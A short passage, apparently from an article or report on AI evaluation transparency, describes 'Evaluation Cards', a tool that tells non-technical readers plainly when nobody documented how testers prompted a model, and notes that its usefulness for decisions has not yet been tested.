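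Evaluation Cards takes a similar approach for readers without technical training. Instead of listing missing settings, it states plainly that nobody documented how testers prompted the model. Two interviewees praised it, one for the time it saves. The researchers have not yet systematically tested whether it helps readers make better decisions.
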